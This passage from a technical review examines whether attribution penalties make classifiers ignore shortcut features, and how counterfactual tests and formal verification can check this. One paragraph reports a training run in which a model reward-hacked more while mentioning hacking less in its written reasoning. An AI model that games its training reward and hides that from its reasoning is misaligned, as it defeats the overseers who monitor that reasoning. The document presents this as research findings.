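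This test somewhat favours Sufficiency, because its training included the same kind of object-only image. But Sufficiency was also more accurate on ordinary images with a random shortcut, where it did not have that advantage.

### Heatmaps that moved further than the behaviour

If one gradient-based heatmap suggests that an attribution penalty worked, a second is only weak confirmation. Dembinsky and colleagues tested six attribution methods on models trained with the attribution objectives. After this training, the three gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, placed more attribution on the object. The three methods that cover or remove parts of the image, including SHAP, improved less, and less consistently.

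They also measured fidelity, meaning how well a heatmap identifies the pixels that affect the network's answer. The test replaces pixels in order of their scores, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest. If the heatmap is faithful, the network's answer changes early in the first run and late in the second.

When the patch shortcut was strongest, the convolutional network trained with all four objectives together was more accurate under shift. It also did better with the object alone and worse with the patch alone, and its heatmaps moved onto the clothing. Yet fidelity fell for all the attribution methods. The network had come to depend less on the patch, but Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the heatmaps further towards the object than it moved the network's behaviour.

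These shortcuts are artificial, and natural ones may behave differently. The researchers used only the input gradient as the attribution during training, and they did not tune the four objectives jointly. They also acknowledge that attribution objectives can work well when their target reflects how the data arose, such as the stress field around a crack in a material.

### Two chest X-ray tasks

In an earlier study, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found a similar mismatch in medical images. They started from the assumption that a network that generalises well should have heatmaps that highlight the right anatomy.

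Their artificial task, in which a network had to decide whether an image contained one cross or two, supported it. In the training images, a small box in one of the bottom corners also revealed the answer, and in the test images the corners were swapped. An ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of test images the wrong way round. Penalties on the gradients outside the crosses stopped the network from relying on the box, although training was unstable. Across all the trained networks, those with better heatmaps tended to generalise better.

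The relationship disappeared in two tasks with real X-rays. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the healthy patients in the training data came from one of two image collections. The second was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the patients with pneumonia had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test data reversed both correlations.

Viviano and colleagues compared several ways of using masks, which were a central circle for the heart task and boxes around the affected areas for pneumonia. One method shuffled the pixels outside the mask during training. ActDiff gave the network both the full image and a shuffled version, and penalised differences between their hidden activations. An adversarial method trained the network so that a second network could not tell those activations apart. GradMask penalised the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the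 two logits. Viviano and colleagues also tested Ross and colleagues' penalty.

The table gives the AUC on the shifted test data. It also gives the overlap between the mask and an equal number of the highest-gradient pixels, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
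| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff raised the pneumonia AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 without improving the overlap. GradMask had the best overlap on that task, but its network did no better than guessing. The quality of the heatmap was therefore not a reliable guide to how well the network performed on this task.

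Ross and colleagues' penalty barely changed the overlap in either task, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about what happens when a penalty succeeds. The penalty may have been too weak. Viviano and colleagues tried strengths only up to 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, although the two settings are not directly comparable. The overlap also depends on which pixels have the largest gradients, so it would not change if all the gradients shrank uniformly.

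GradMask is a fairer test because it did change the heatmaps. Ordinary networks trained and tested without the misleading correlations had an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task and 0.76 on pneumonia. Measured against those scores, GradMask recovered about a sixth of the AUC lost to the shift on the heart task and half of it on pneumonia. Without the correlations, GradMask's AUC was 0.94 and 0.75, so the penalty barely affected performance when there was no shift. ActDiff's AUC fell to 0.63 and 0.60 under the same conditions.

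As in the clothing experiments, the researchers chose the settings using shifted data, which favours every method in the table, but the masks put all of them at a disadvantage. As Zech and colleagues' work suggests, the source of an X-ray affects the whole image, and so does the direction of the beam. A network could therefore have satisfied the penalty and still used the shortcut inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their results can't distinguish it from a gradient that was small only at the training images.

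### Do the masks explain the gains?

Even when accuracy rises after training on attributions, the attributions may not be the reason. The clearest example is in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. Such models often guess from the question's wording alone. If most yes-or-no questions in the training data have the answer "no", a model can do well by answering "no" without using the image. The VQA-CP benchmark exposes this by changing how common each answer is between training and testing.

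The methods HINT and SCR train the model to have larger gradients on the image regions that people consider relevant. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP considerably. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions.

| Regions favoured in training | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
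| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training acted as regularisation, which weakened the model's learned preference for common answers. Accuracy on the training data fell by 6 to 14 points, as expected if they are right. Nearly all of HINT's gain came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2%. The more common answer to these questions changed from "no" in the training data to "yes" in the test data.

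They then removed the image regions from the method. On a random 1% of the training examples, they added a penalty that pushed the score of every possible answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Accuracy rose to 48.9%.

Training on the relevant regions produced better-placed gradients than training on the wrong ones, but in 70% of HINT's correct answers the most influential region was still not among the three most relevant. The experiment shows that a gain in accuracy can't be credited to the masks without a comparison with random masks. It doesn't show that suppressing a shortcut's attribution is useless, because the shortcut was in the question, where no mask on the image could have covered it.

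Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object to how researchers evaluate these methods. The models receive descriptions of image regions from another network, which often omits or misdescribes the relevant object. In those cases, the model can't learn to use the correct information because it never receives it. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this, the methods could be much more effective.

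### When plausible heatmaps are informative

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) made the comparison with random masks and got a more favourable result. VisFIS combines the four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested separately. On questions about computer-generated scenes, it raised accuracy under shift from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random masks, accuracy fell to 33.3%, so the content of the masks mattered. On two datasets of real photographs, VisFIS raised accuracy by two to three points.

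They also measured how often irrelevant objects changed the model's answer. They gave the model only the relevant objects, then added random selections of irrelevant ones and checked whether the answer changed.

| Training | Accuracy under shift | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 77.9% |
| Penalty on the attribution of irrelevant objects | 38.9% | 76.3% |
| Alignment of attributions with the mask | 41.6% | 79.5% |
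| Relevant objects alone | 40.9% | 90.8% |
| Same output with and without irrelevant objects | 35.9% | 93.1% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 91.7% |

The attribution penalty raised accuracy by about two points, but the answers depended on irrelevant objects as much as before. This is unusually direct evidence that a penalty can succeed without making a model invariant to irrelevant inputs. However, Ying and colleagues hid each object by replacing its description with a fixed list of numbers, and only some of the methods had included such inputs in training. Those methods may have scored well on this measurement partly because the inputs were familiar.

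Training the model directly to keep its output unchanged had the opposite effect, making its answers the most stable of all but slightly lowering its accuracy under shift. A likely reason is that this shift changed the mix of question types and not the relation between irrelevant objects and answers, so a model could depend less on irrelevant objects without becoming more accurate on this test.

Ying and colleagues call a heatmap plausible if it agrees with what people consider important, and faithful if it identifies what the model uses. They propose that plausible heatmaps are informative when they are also faithful. In about four million predictions, plausibility was closely related to accuracy when the heatmap was faithful. The chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible heatmaps to about 90% for the most plausible. When the heatmap was unfaithful, plausibility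 had almost no relation to accuracy.

This supports a weaker version of the original inference, in which a good heatmap counts as evidence once someone has shown it is faithful. But to show this, developers have to remove parts of the input and observe the output, so they need a behavioural test anyway. The relationship is also only a correlation, as Ying and colleagues point out. Their measures also didn't help predict which models would cope with the shift. Accuracy on familiar data alone correlated with accuracy under shift at 0.863, and adding the measures of the model's reasoning lowered the correlation to 0.852.

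### Text classifiers

A text classifier can satisfy an attribution objective in one layer while using other words in other layers. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with an extra objective that pushed the models' attributions towards the words that justify the label. The researchers then checked the result with attribution methods not used in training.

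One version of the objective acted on the attention weights in the top layer, and another acted on attention combined across all layers. The researchers also trained some models under a constraint that forced the objective close to its best possible value.

The table shows how well two attribution methods ranked the marked words above the others, where random scores would give about 50. DecompX traces each word's contribution through the whole network. The table also gives F1, an accuracy measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, on two kinds of review that the models had not trained on.

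| Training | Top-layer attention | DecompX | F1, longer film reviews | F1, Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 57.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Objective on the top layer | 78.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| Objective on the top layer, constrained | 87.6 | 56.8 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Objective on all layers, constrained | 63.2 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 92.4 |

When the objective was applied to the top layer, attention there moved sharply towards the marked words, but DecompX attributions barely changed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model kept using other words in lower layers, where the objective could not detect them. F1 on new kinds of review still rose a little, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly. As in visual question answering, the gain does not seem to come from greater use of the marked words.

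Applying the constrained objective to all layers made the model use the marked words more, according to every attribution method tested, but F1 fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points on all four kinds of unfamiliar review. The study did not plant a shortcut, so some of the unmarked words may have been useful, and a model that stopped using them would lose accuracy. The results also come from one task and one pretrained model.

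Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, are more positive about this kind of training. They tested models on unfamiliar datasets, on examples that people had edited to change the meaning, and on artificial sentences that test specific language skills. Across two tasks and six datasets, attribution objectives had little effect on familiar data but could greatly improve performance on unfamiliar data, even when people had marked the important words in only a few training examples. Ferreira and colleagues also found better performance with the usual form of training, but they dispute the explanation that the models improve because they rely on the marked words.

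### A comparison with written reasoning

Training can also suppress visible signs of unwanted behaviour other than input attributions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of earning a high training score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

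## How can changing the input test whether the model ignores a feature?

A developer can change only the feature in an input and compare the model's outputs on the two versions, which form a counterfactual pair. This test shows that the smoothstep classifier uses the patch, because adding a patch changes its logit even though its gradient is zero with and without one. In a well-made pair, only the feature can explain a change in the output, whereas a test on shifted data compares different sets of images, which may differ in many ways.

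### The steps of the test

1. Name the feature and the sense of "ignore". To test whether a skin classifier ignores the patch's own pixels, replace only those pixels. To test whether it ignores real patches, also change whatever a real patch would change, such as the tint on the skin around it. Changing the input can't show whether the hidden layers still carry the feature.
2. Choose replacement values that the model could meet in use. For patches, that means several colours, sizes and positions as well as no patch. Malignant lesions need patches too, although no training image shows one.
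3. Make pairs that differ only in the feature. Penzel and Denzler list three ways: take new photographs, design an edit by hand, or use a generative model. It also helps to make sham pairs, for example by blending a piece of ordinary skin into the image where the patch would go. If the output changes as much for these, the model is reacting to the editing.
4. Compare logits as well as labels, because a patch can shift the logits without changing the label. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, accordingly call a feature spurious if changing it never alters the correct label but can shift the model's logit by more than a set threshold.
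5. Report both the average size of the change and the largest change. Signed changes can cancel. If a patch raises the logit by 3 in half the images and lowers it by 3 in the rest, the signed average is zero and the average size is 3.
6. Repeat the test with known proxies changed together, in case one makes up for another.

### What no change in 1,000 pairs shows

Suppose that a developer adds a patch to $n$ images and no prediction changes. The true rate of change could still be above zero. If a share $\pi$ of all such images would change, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent ones is $(1-\pi)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this to interpret small drug trials without side effects. Setting the chance equal to $\alpha$ gives the upper limit

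$$\pi_u = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the limit is about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. This approximation is called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The limit is 26% for 10 pairs, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. At 0.3%, a patch could still change the diagnosis of 300 in every 100,000 patients. If one of the 1,000 predictions changes, the limit rises to about 0.47%.

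The pairs have to be independent. Fifty edits of one photograph mostly test how the model treats that photograph. Ten melanoma images with five different patches each make 50 pairs. If no prediction changed, the formula would give a limit of 5.8%. But for a claim about melanomas in general, the sample is ten images, so the limit is 26%.

The rate can also be high in one group even when it is low overall. Of 1,000 images drawn at random from the skin-cancer collection, only about 105 would show malignant lesions, so the limit for those lesions would be 2.8%. A developer should sample malignant lesions separately, because the dangerous error is to call one benign.

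The formula also applies to the largest change in the sample. With 95% confidence, at most about $3/n$ of all pairs from the same source would change by more than that amount. We don't know how much those rare pairs might change.

### Small effects and a stated tolerance

When researchers compare averages and find no statistically significant difference, they often conclude that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes this as a common error, since a small or noisy sample can miss a large effect. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, short of measuring everyone. But researchers can show that an effect is smaller than a tolerance they set in advance. For back pain, the tolerance might be 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, the point at which patients start to say they feel slightly better. For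 a diagnostic model, it might be the largest change in probability that would never alter a doctor's decision.

Lakens describes a procedure that uses two one-sided tests. If the mean change is $\bar d$, its standard error is $s$ and the tolerance is $\varepsilon$, the effect counts as negligible when

$$\frac{\bar d + \varepsilon}{s} > t \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s} < -t ,$$

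where $t$ is about 1.65 for large samples and a 5% error rate. Take a tolerance of 3 percentage points and a mean change of 1 point. With a standard error of 2 points, the change is not significant, but it fails the equivalence test because the true effect could exceed 3 points. With a standard error of 0.5, the change is significant and passes.

Tiny but statistically significant effects occur in practice. Penzel and Denzler darkened the background of a photograph in small steps and recorded the output of three networks that tell cats from dogs. The output moved by an average of only 0.006 to 0.06 percentage points per step, and no network changed its answer, but all three effects were significant at the 1% level. Without a tolerance for such small effects, we would have to conclude that every network uses the background.

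An equivalence test on the signed mean can still miss effects that cancel. A developer can avoid this by counting the pairs in which the logit changes by more than the tolerance in either direction and applying the rule of three if the count is zero.

### Positive controls and graded changes

Finding no change can also mean that the test failed. If an editing program paints patches that don't look like sticking plasters, a model that depends on real ones may not react. Developers can check for this with a positive control, a model they know uses the feature, such as an unpenalised network trained on the same biased data. If its output doesn't change either, developers can't conclude anything about the penalised network from the test.

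Penzel and Denzler trained four types of network on skin-lesion images in which half the benign moles had coloured patches, and again on images without patches. They then gradually blended patches into ten melanoma images that the networks had classified correctly.

To measure the response, they estimated the slope of the output $F$ at $m$ evenly spaced strengths $x_1, \dots, x_m$ of the property and averaged its size:

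$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}(x_i)\right| .$$

They call this the expected property gradient magnitude. The slopes are calculated from differences between outputs at neighbouring steps, so unlike an input gradient, the score covers the whole range of the edit. The table shows how far the output moves per step on average, in percentage points.

| Network | Trained with patches | Trained without patches | Ordinary photographs only |
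|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.531 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.495 | 0.018 | 0.066 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.519 | 0.001 | 0.081 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.208 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

Each network trained with patches reacted at least eight times as strongly as the same type trained without them. On average, the biased ResNet18's prediction changed from melanoma to healthy. A developer could test a penalised network with the same edits and see whether its score is closer to those of the networks trained with patches or without them.

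The score is not enough on its own, because it counts every rise and fall in the output. An output that wobbles can score as highly as one that crosses the decision threshold once. When Penzel and Denzler darkened an animal's fur, a network trained on unbiased data scored 0.99 points per step. Two networks trained on data where fur colour predicted the species scored only slightly higher, at 1.09 and 1.10, but they were the only ones whose answers changed.

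Penzel and Denzler also check whether a response is systematic by shuffling the outputs 10,000 times and recalculating the score. In a steady response, neighbouring outputs differ less than they do in random order, while shuffling noise makes little difference. The result applies to the image they edited, so a claim about images in general requires testing many images.

### Paired edits of text

Deleting a word can change a text's meaning, so simple replacement often fails. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) instead had language models write and check the edits. The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they had trained to decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither.

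GPT-4o generated 625 surface patterns, each with a line of code that detects it. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code, tested which patterns were associated with a label, repeated the test on held-out data, and kept ten. The ten included words shared between the sentences, associated with "entailment", and negation in the second sentence, associated with "contradiction".

A screening step then used examples where a pattern was present but the usual label was wrong, such as a second sentence that contains "not" without contradicting the first. A pattern passed if a model predicted "contradiction" more often for these examples than for examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both models. But examples with and without a pattern can differ in other ways, so this step could not show that the pattern itself caused the predictions.

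For the causal check, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove a pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. Code confirmed the removal, and a second language model judged the relation without seeing the intended label. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. Nine patterns counted as used for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing shared words had the largest effects, lowering the probability by 11 to 15 points on average.

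The tenth pattern shows why a failed significance test is weak evidence that a model ignores a feature. The pattern pairs a word such as "always" in the first sentence with a word such as "never" in the second, and it had the strongest association with its label of all ten. Ravuru and Srivastava classified it as not used by either model. Yet removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing two of the patterns they classified as used by BERT. The test had only 27 pairs, and a rough 95% interval for the change runs from −17 to +2 points.

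Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test had little statistical power, but they consider the result consistent with the model not using the feature. The result is also consistent with an effect as large as any confirmed pattern's. If changes vary this much from pair to pair, an equivalence test with a tolerance of 3 points would need about 520 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero.

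A different difficulty arose in a test on film reviews, where the patterns were lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". The causal check found that BERT used none of the 13 patterns it could test. A review classifier almost certainly uses such words, but the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so other words still expressed it and the prediction barely moved. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected the result for a different reason, which was that these words express the sentiment that the task measures.

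### Features that can replace each other

To find out how often a test misses a real dependence, researchers need models whose dependence they already know. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 such models. Each combines an object detector with a second detector for some attribute, and lowers the object's score by an adjustable amount when the attribute is missing. A bird detector might give a lower score when the bird is not on a beach. The models cover 18 types of attribute, including colour, material, setting and a person's age or gender.

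The team used these models to test SAIA, an AI agent that proposes attributes, generates and edits images to test them, and revises its conclusion if new images don't score as it predicted. They also built ten models that depend on two attributes. Five of these give a full score only if both attributes are present, and the other five give one if either is present.

| Full score requires | SAIA found both | Found one | Found neither |
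|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either attribute | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

One of the "either" models detects benches and responds fully if the bench is wooden or on a beach. If a wooden bench is on a beach, changing only the material or only the setting leaves the model's score unchanged. The dependence shows only when the bench is metal and away from the beach. The researchers suggest that SAIA may also have stopped searching after it found one attribute. Five models of each kind give only a rough success rate, and the built-in rules are simpler than anything a network is likely to learn.

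Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Alavi's cat and dog images have eight shortcuts that can each be present or absent, which gives $2^8 = 256$ versions of every picture. A developer can start by changing all the known proxies at once, then change them separately if the output changes. Single changes are still necessary if the output stays the same, because the effects of changing several inputs together can cancel.

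UNMASK ran two complementary kinds of test on toxic online comments. All ten patterns counted as used by BERT when the edits removed all the patterns in a comment together, but interjections no longer passed when the edits removed only them (p = 0.068).

### Noise in the object and the background

Adding noise to a region takes much less work than replacing it realistically. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, outlined the objects in about 26,000 photographs and then added random noise either to the object or to the background. Some models tolerate noise better than others, wherever it falls. To allow for this, the researchers defined relative foreground sensitivity as

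$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)},$$

where $a_{\text{bg}}$ is the accuracy with noise in the background, $a_{\text{fg}}$ the accuracy with noise in the object, and $\bar a$ their average. A model that is right 90% of the time with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object scores $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. Each model faced about 5,000 test images at seven noise levels, with ten random draws per level.

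ResNets trained to resist adversarial examples had the lowest scores, so they relied more on backgrounds, relative to objects, than ordinary ResNets did. This difference was not visible in the Grad-CAM heatmaps, which on average overlapped the object to a similar degree in all the models, despite large differences in measured sensitivity.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the approach to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Paid annotators judged 5,000 pairs of a class and a visual feature, and classed 630 of the features as spurious because they lay outside the object. Relative core sensitivity compares accuracy under noise in the core regions with accuracy under noise elsewhere, again adjusting for the model's general tolerance of noise. Some of the 42 pretrained models had the same accuracy on ordinary images but very different accuracy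 when everything outside the core regions was noisy.

These scores are better for ranking models than for showing that one of them ignores a feature. A model that misclassifies 60% of images when only the background is noisy still gets the highest possible foreground score, 1, if it misclassifies every image when only the object is noisy. Weak noise also leaves a patch visible, and strong noise produces images unlike anything in training. Tests that show only the object or only the shortcut avoid the noise, but they use unusual images too.

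### When an edit changes something else

Edits rarely change only one feature. Chen, Weissl and Stocco's testing program, Detect, adjusts one internal setting of an image generator at a time. These settings scored 0.75 on a measure of how well they separate features, and adding glasses to a face may also alter the shading or the eyebrows. Detect does not account for such minor side effects, so if the altered eyebrows change the model's output, the test attributes that change to the glasses.

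An edit can also change the correct answer, in which case a good model's output should change. When a human reviewer checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits, the original label was still correct in 94. Five of the six failures were among the 50 edits of sentence pairs. A perfect classifier that ignored the pattern would still show an average drop of 10 points across those 50 edits if its probability for the original label fell from 100% to zero on the five failures. That is within the range of drops for the confirmed patterns, which was 7 to 15 points.

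There are reasons to doubt that this explains the results. All five were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely", and one pattern that BERT used had almost no average effect on RoBERTa under the same edits. But the reviewer checked only five edits per pattern, and even five successes out of five would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

Sometimes it is unclear whether changing the input has also changed the correct answer. The largest effect on toxic comments, a drop of about 67 points, came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Ravuru and Srivastava list these words as a shortcut, but a comment may really be less toxic without them.

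An image generator's biases can affect the test. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues examined a tie detector that depends on the wearer being a man. Their image generator almost always drew a man when prompted for "a person wearing a tie", so the wearer's gender hardly varied across the pictures. SAIA still found the dependence, even when the researchers replaced every "person" in its prompts with "man", but it needed more rounds. A simpler test that used only the generator's default pictures could have missed it.

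An effect measured on generated images can also be the wrong size. SAIA found that YOLOv8, an object detector, gave higher scores to pedestrians near a crosswalk. The average gap was 0.21 on generated images and 0.42 on real ones. For CLIP's recognition of teachers in classrooms, the gap was 0.05 on generated images and 0.02 on real ones. Real photographs with and without a crosswalk also differ in other ways, so neither figure is exact. But the effect had the same direction in generated and real images, which makes it less likely that the generator created it.

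### Values and features that nobody tests

The bound of $3/n$ covers only the kinds of change the developer made. Penzel and Denzler photographed toy animals on a turntable and measured how well CLIP matched each view to the animal's name. The match was best from the side and worst from the front and back. Comparing only the front and back views would have missed most of the effect. Similarly, a skin classifier that ignores blue patches might still respond to green ones.

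The result also applies only to the weights the developer tested, so the test needs to be repeated after any further training. During training on photographs of faces, some of Penzel and Denzler's networks responded strongly to hair colour after one epoch and hardly at all after another, even late in training. The two DenseNets they examined most closely classified the original photograph correctly after every epoch.

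Most of these methods also need someone to name the feature first. UNMASK searches for features automatically, but it can find only those that a line of code can detect, which excludes topic and style. On the toxic comments, its ten patterns included words for six of the eight identity groups marked in the dataset, but none for men or women.

Detect can miss features, especially in penalised models. To save time, it ranks the generator's settings by how strongly the model responds to tiny changes in them, usually measured by a gradient, and tests only the highest-ranked. It could therefore skip a feature whose gradient has been suppressed. Developers checking an attribution penalty should choose the features to test from knowledge of the data, or from an unpenalised model trained on the same images.

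## Can it be proved that a model ignores a feature?

Some models can be proved to ignore certain features. The simplest way to guarantee this is to remove the feature from the input. If a loan model never receives the applicant's age, its output cannot depend on that input. Setting every first-layer weight on age to zero gives the same guarantee, and anyone with access to the weights can check it.

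Developers can overwrite pixels in an image, though they can't delete them. If hospital tokens always appear in the same corner, painting that corner grey in every image guarantees that the classifier ignores the corner's original pixels. Patches on skin are harder to remove because their position varies. If a program finds each patch and paints over it, the grey shape still indicates that a patch was there.

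Removing a feature from a model's inputs proves only that changing that feature alone can't change the output. The model can still use proxies for it. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) describe a credit model that receives neither race nor gender but can use postcodes as a proxy for race and first names as a proxy for gender. They add that a lender may want the model to use age above some threshold and ignore it below. That lender cannot remove age from the inputs, so it needs a proof that the trained network ignores age below the threshold.

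### Interval bound propagation

A test on pairs of inputs covers only those pairs, while a proof has to cover every input in a stated region. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing a feature with its whole range and calculating what the network could output:

1. Give the feature a lower and an upper bound, and give each fixed input two equal bounds.
2. For each unit in the next layer, calculate the smallest and largest possible weighted sum. With weights $w_i$, bias $b$ and incoming bounds $\underline{z}_i$ and $\overline{z}_i$, the smallest is
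$$\underline{h} = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i\,\underline{z}_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i\,\overline{z}_i .$$
The largest swaps the two kinds of bound.
3. Apply the ReLU to both bounds. This is valid because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises.
4. Repeat for each layer, then read the possible outputs from the final bounds.

Take the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.1x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.1x_2)$$

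with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.1x_2)$ | 1 | 1.1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1x_2)$ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Output | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The true output is always 1, because the two terms in $0.1x_2$ cancel. The bounds are wider because they are calculated as if the hidden units were independent. The output could reach the lower bound of 0.9 only if $x_2$ were 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which the lower bound is −1.8, although the true output never falls below −0.6.

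The true outputs always lie within the bounds, so the bounds never certify a false invariance, though loose ones can fail to prove a true one. In the earlier network with two hidden units, the gradient was zero at both training values even though the patch moved the logit from −3 to 3. Interval bounds on the logit for patch strengths between 0 and 1 run from −6 to 6, so the developer can't use them to certify that the network ignores the patch.

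Loose bounds can also be enough. If the classifier labels an input "benign" whenever the output exceeds 0.5, bounds of 0.9 and 1.1 prove that $x_2$ never changes the label.

Some methods carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. Both hidden units in the example receive inputs that are never negative, so such a method keeps $1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_2$, subtracts the second from the first and gets exactly 1. But it has to approximate when a unit's input can be either positive or negative.

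Bounds on the gradient can also prove invariance if they show that the gradient is zero throughout the range, not just at the training points. One version of Ghitu and colleagues' method calculates an upper bound on the gradient's size over a whole neighbourhood, which also limits how much the output can change there.

### Splitting the problem

Splitting the range makes the bounds tighter. With $x_2$ between 0 and 0.5, the output bounds are 0.95 and 1.05, and the other half of the range has the same bounds. With $n$ equal pieces, the bounds lie within $0.1/n$ of 1. A hundred pieces are therefore enough to prove that the output stays within 0.001 of 1, but no finite number of pieces is enough to prove that it equals 1. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, since splitting each of ten inputs into 100 pieces produces $10^{20}$ boxes.

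Exact methods instead split the problem into cases by fixing whether each ReLU is on or off. The network is linear in each case, so a solver can find its smallest and largest outputs exactly. But $n$ units have $2^n$ combinations of on and off (Biswas and Rajan, 2022, *Fairify*), which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units.

Many combinations never occur for any input, so a good solver can skip them. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that exact verification is NP-complete for the most common networks and properties, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents a tool that can prove fairness by exploring every path through a network, but the number of paths is the tool's main obstacle.

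Most leading verifiers combine the two approaches in a procedure called branch and bound, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. The verifier first calculates bounds with a fast method. If these don't prove the property, it splits the problem, either by dividing an input's range or by separating the on and off cases of a hidden unit, and calculates new bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a real counterexample.

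### Proving that a protected attribute never changes a decision

Fairness researchers have used these methods to check whether a person's race, sex or age can change a network's decision. A classifier $f$ has dependency fairness for the attribute $x_j$ if

$$f(x) = f(x')$$

for every two people $x$ and $x'$ who differ only in $x_j$. Urban and colleagues call the same property causal fairness. It is coordinate invariance of the decision but not of the score, which can still change as long as it stays on the same side of the threshold.

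To prove that a model ignores a feature, a verifier has to compare two copies of the network. Suppose that in the example above $x_1$ can be anything from 0 to 100. Interval bounds on the output then run from −0.1 to 100.1, and they don't show whether $x_2$ affects the output. But if two copies receive the same $x_1$ and different values of $x_2$, each hidden unit differs by at most 0.1 between them, so their outputs differ by at most 0.2.

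*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates the search with a tiny hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex and 0 to 5 years of experience, which makes 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. Bounds computed over all the pairs at once are too loose to show whether each pair gets the same decision. For interview scores of 4 and 5, the bounds are positive for both men and women, which proves that those 12 pairs get the same decision. A separate calculation for a score of 3 proves the same for six more pairs. Six of the remaining 12 pairs get different decisions, so no amount of splitting could certify the whole network.

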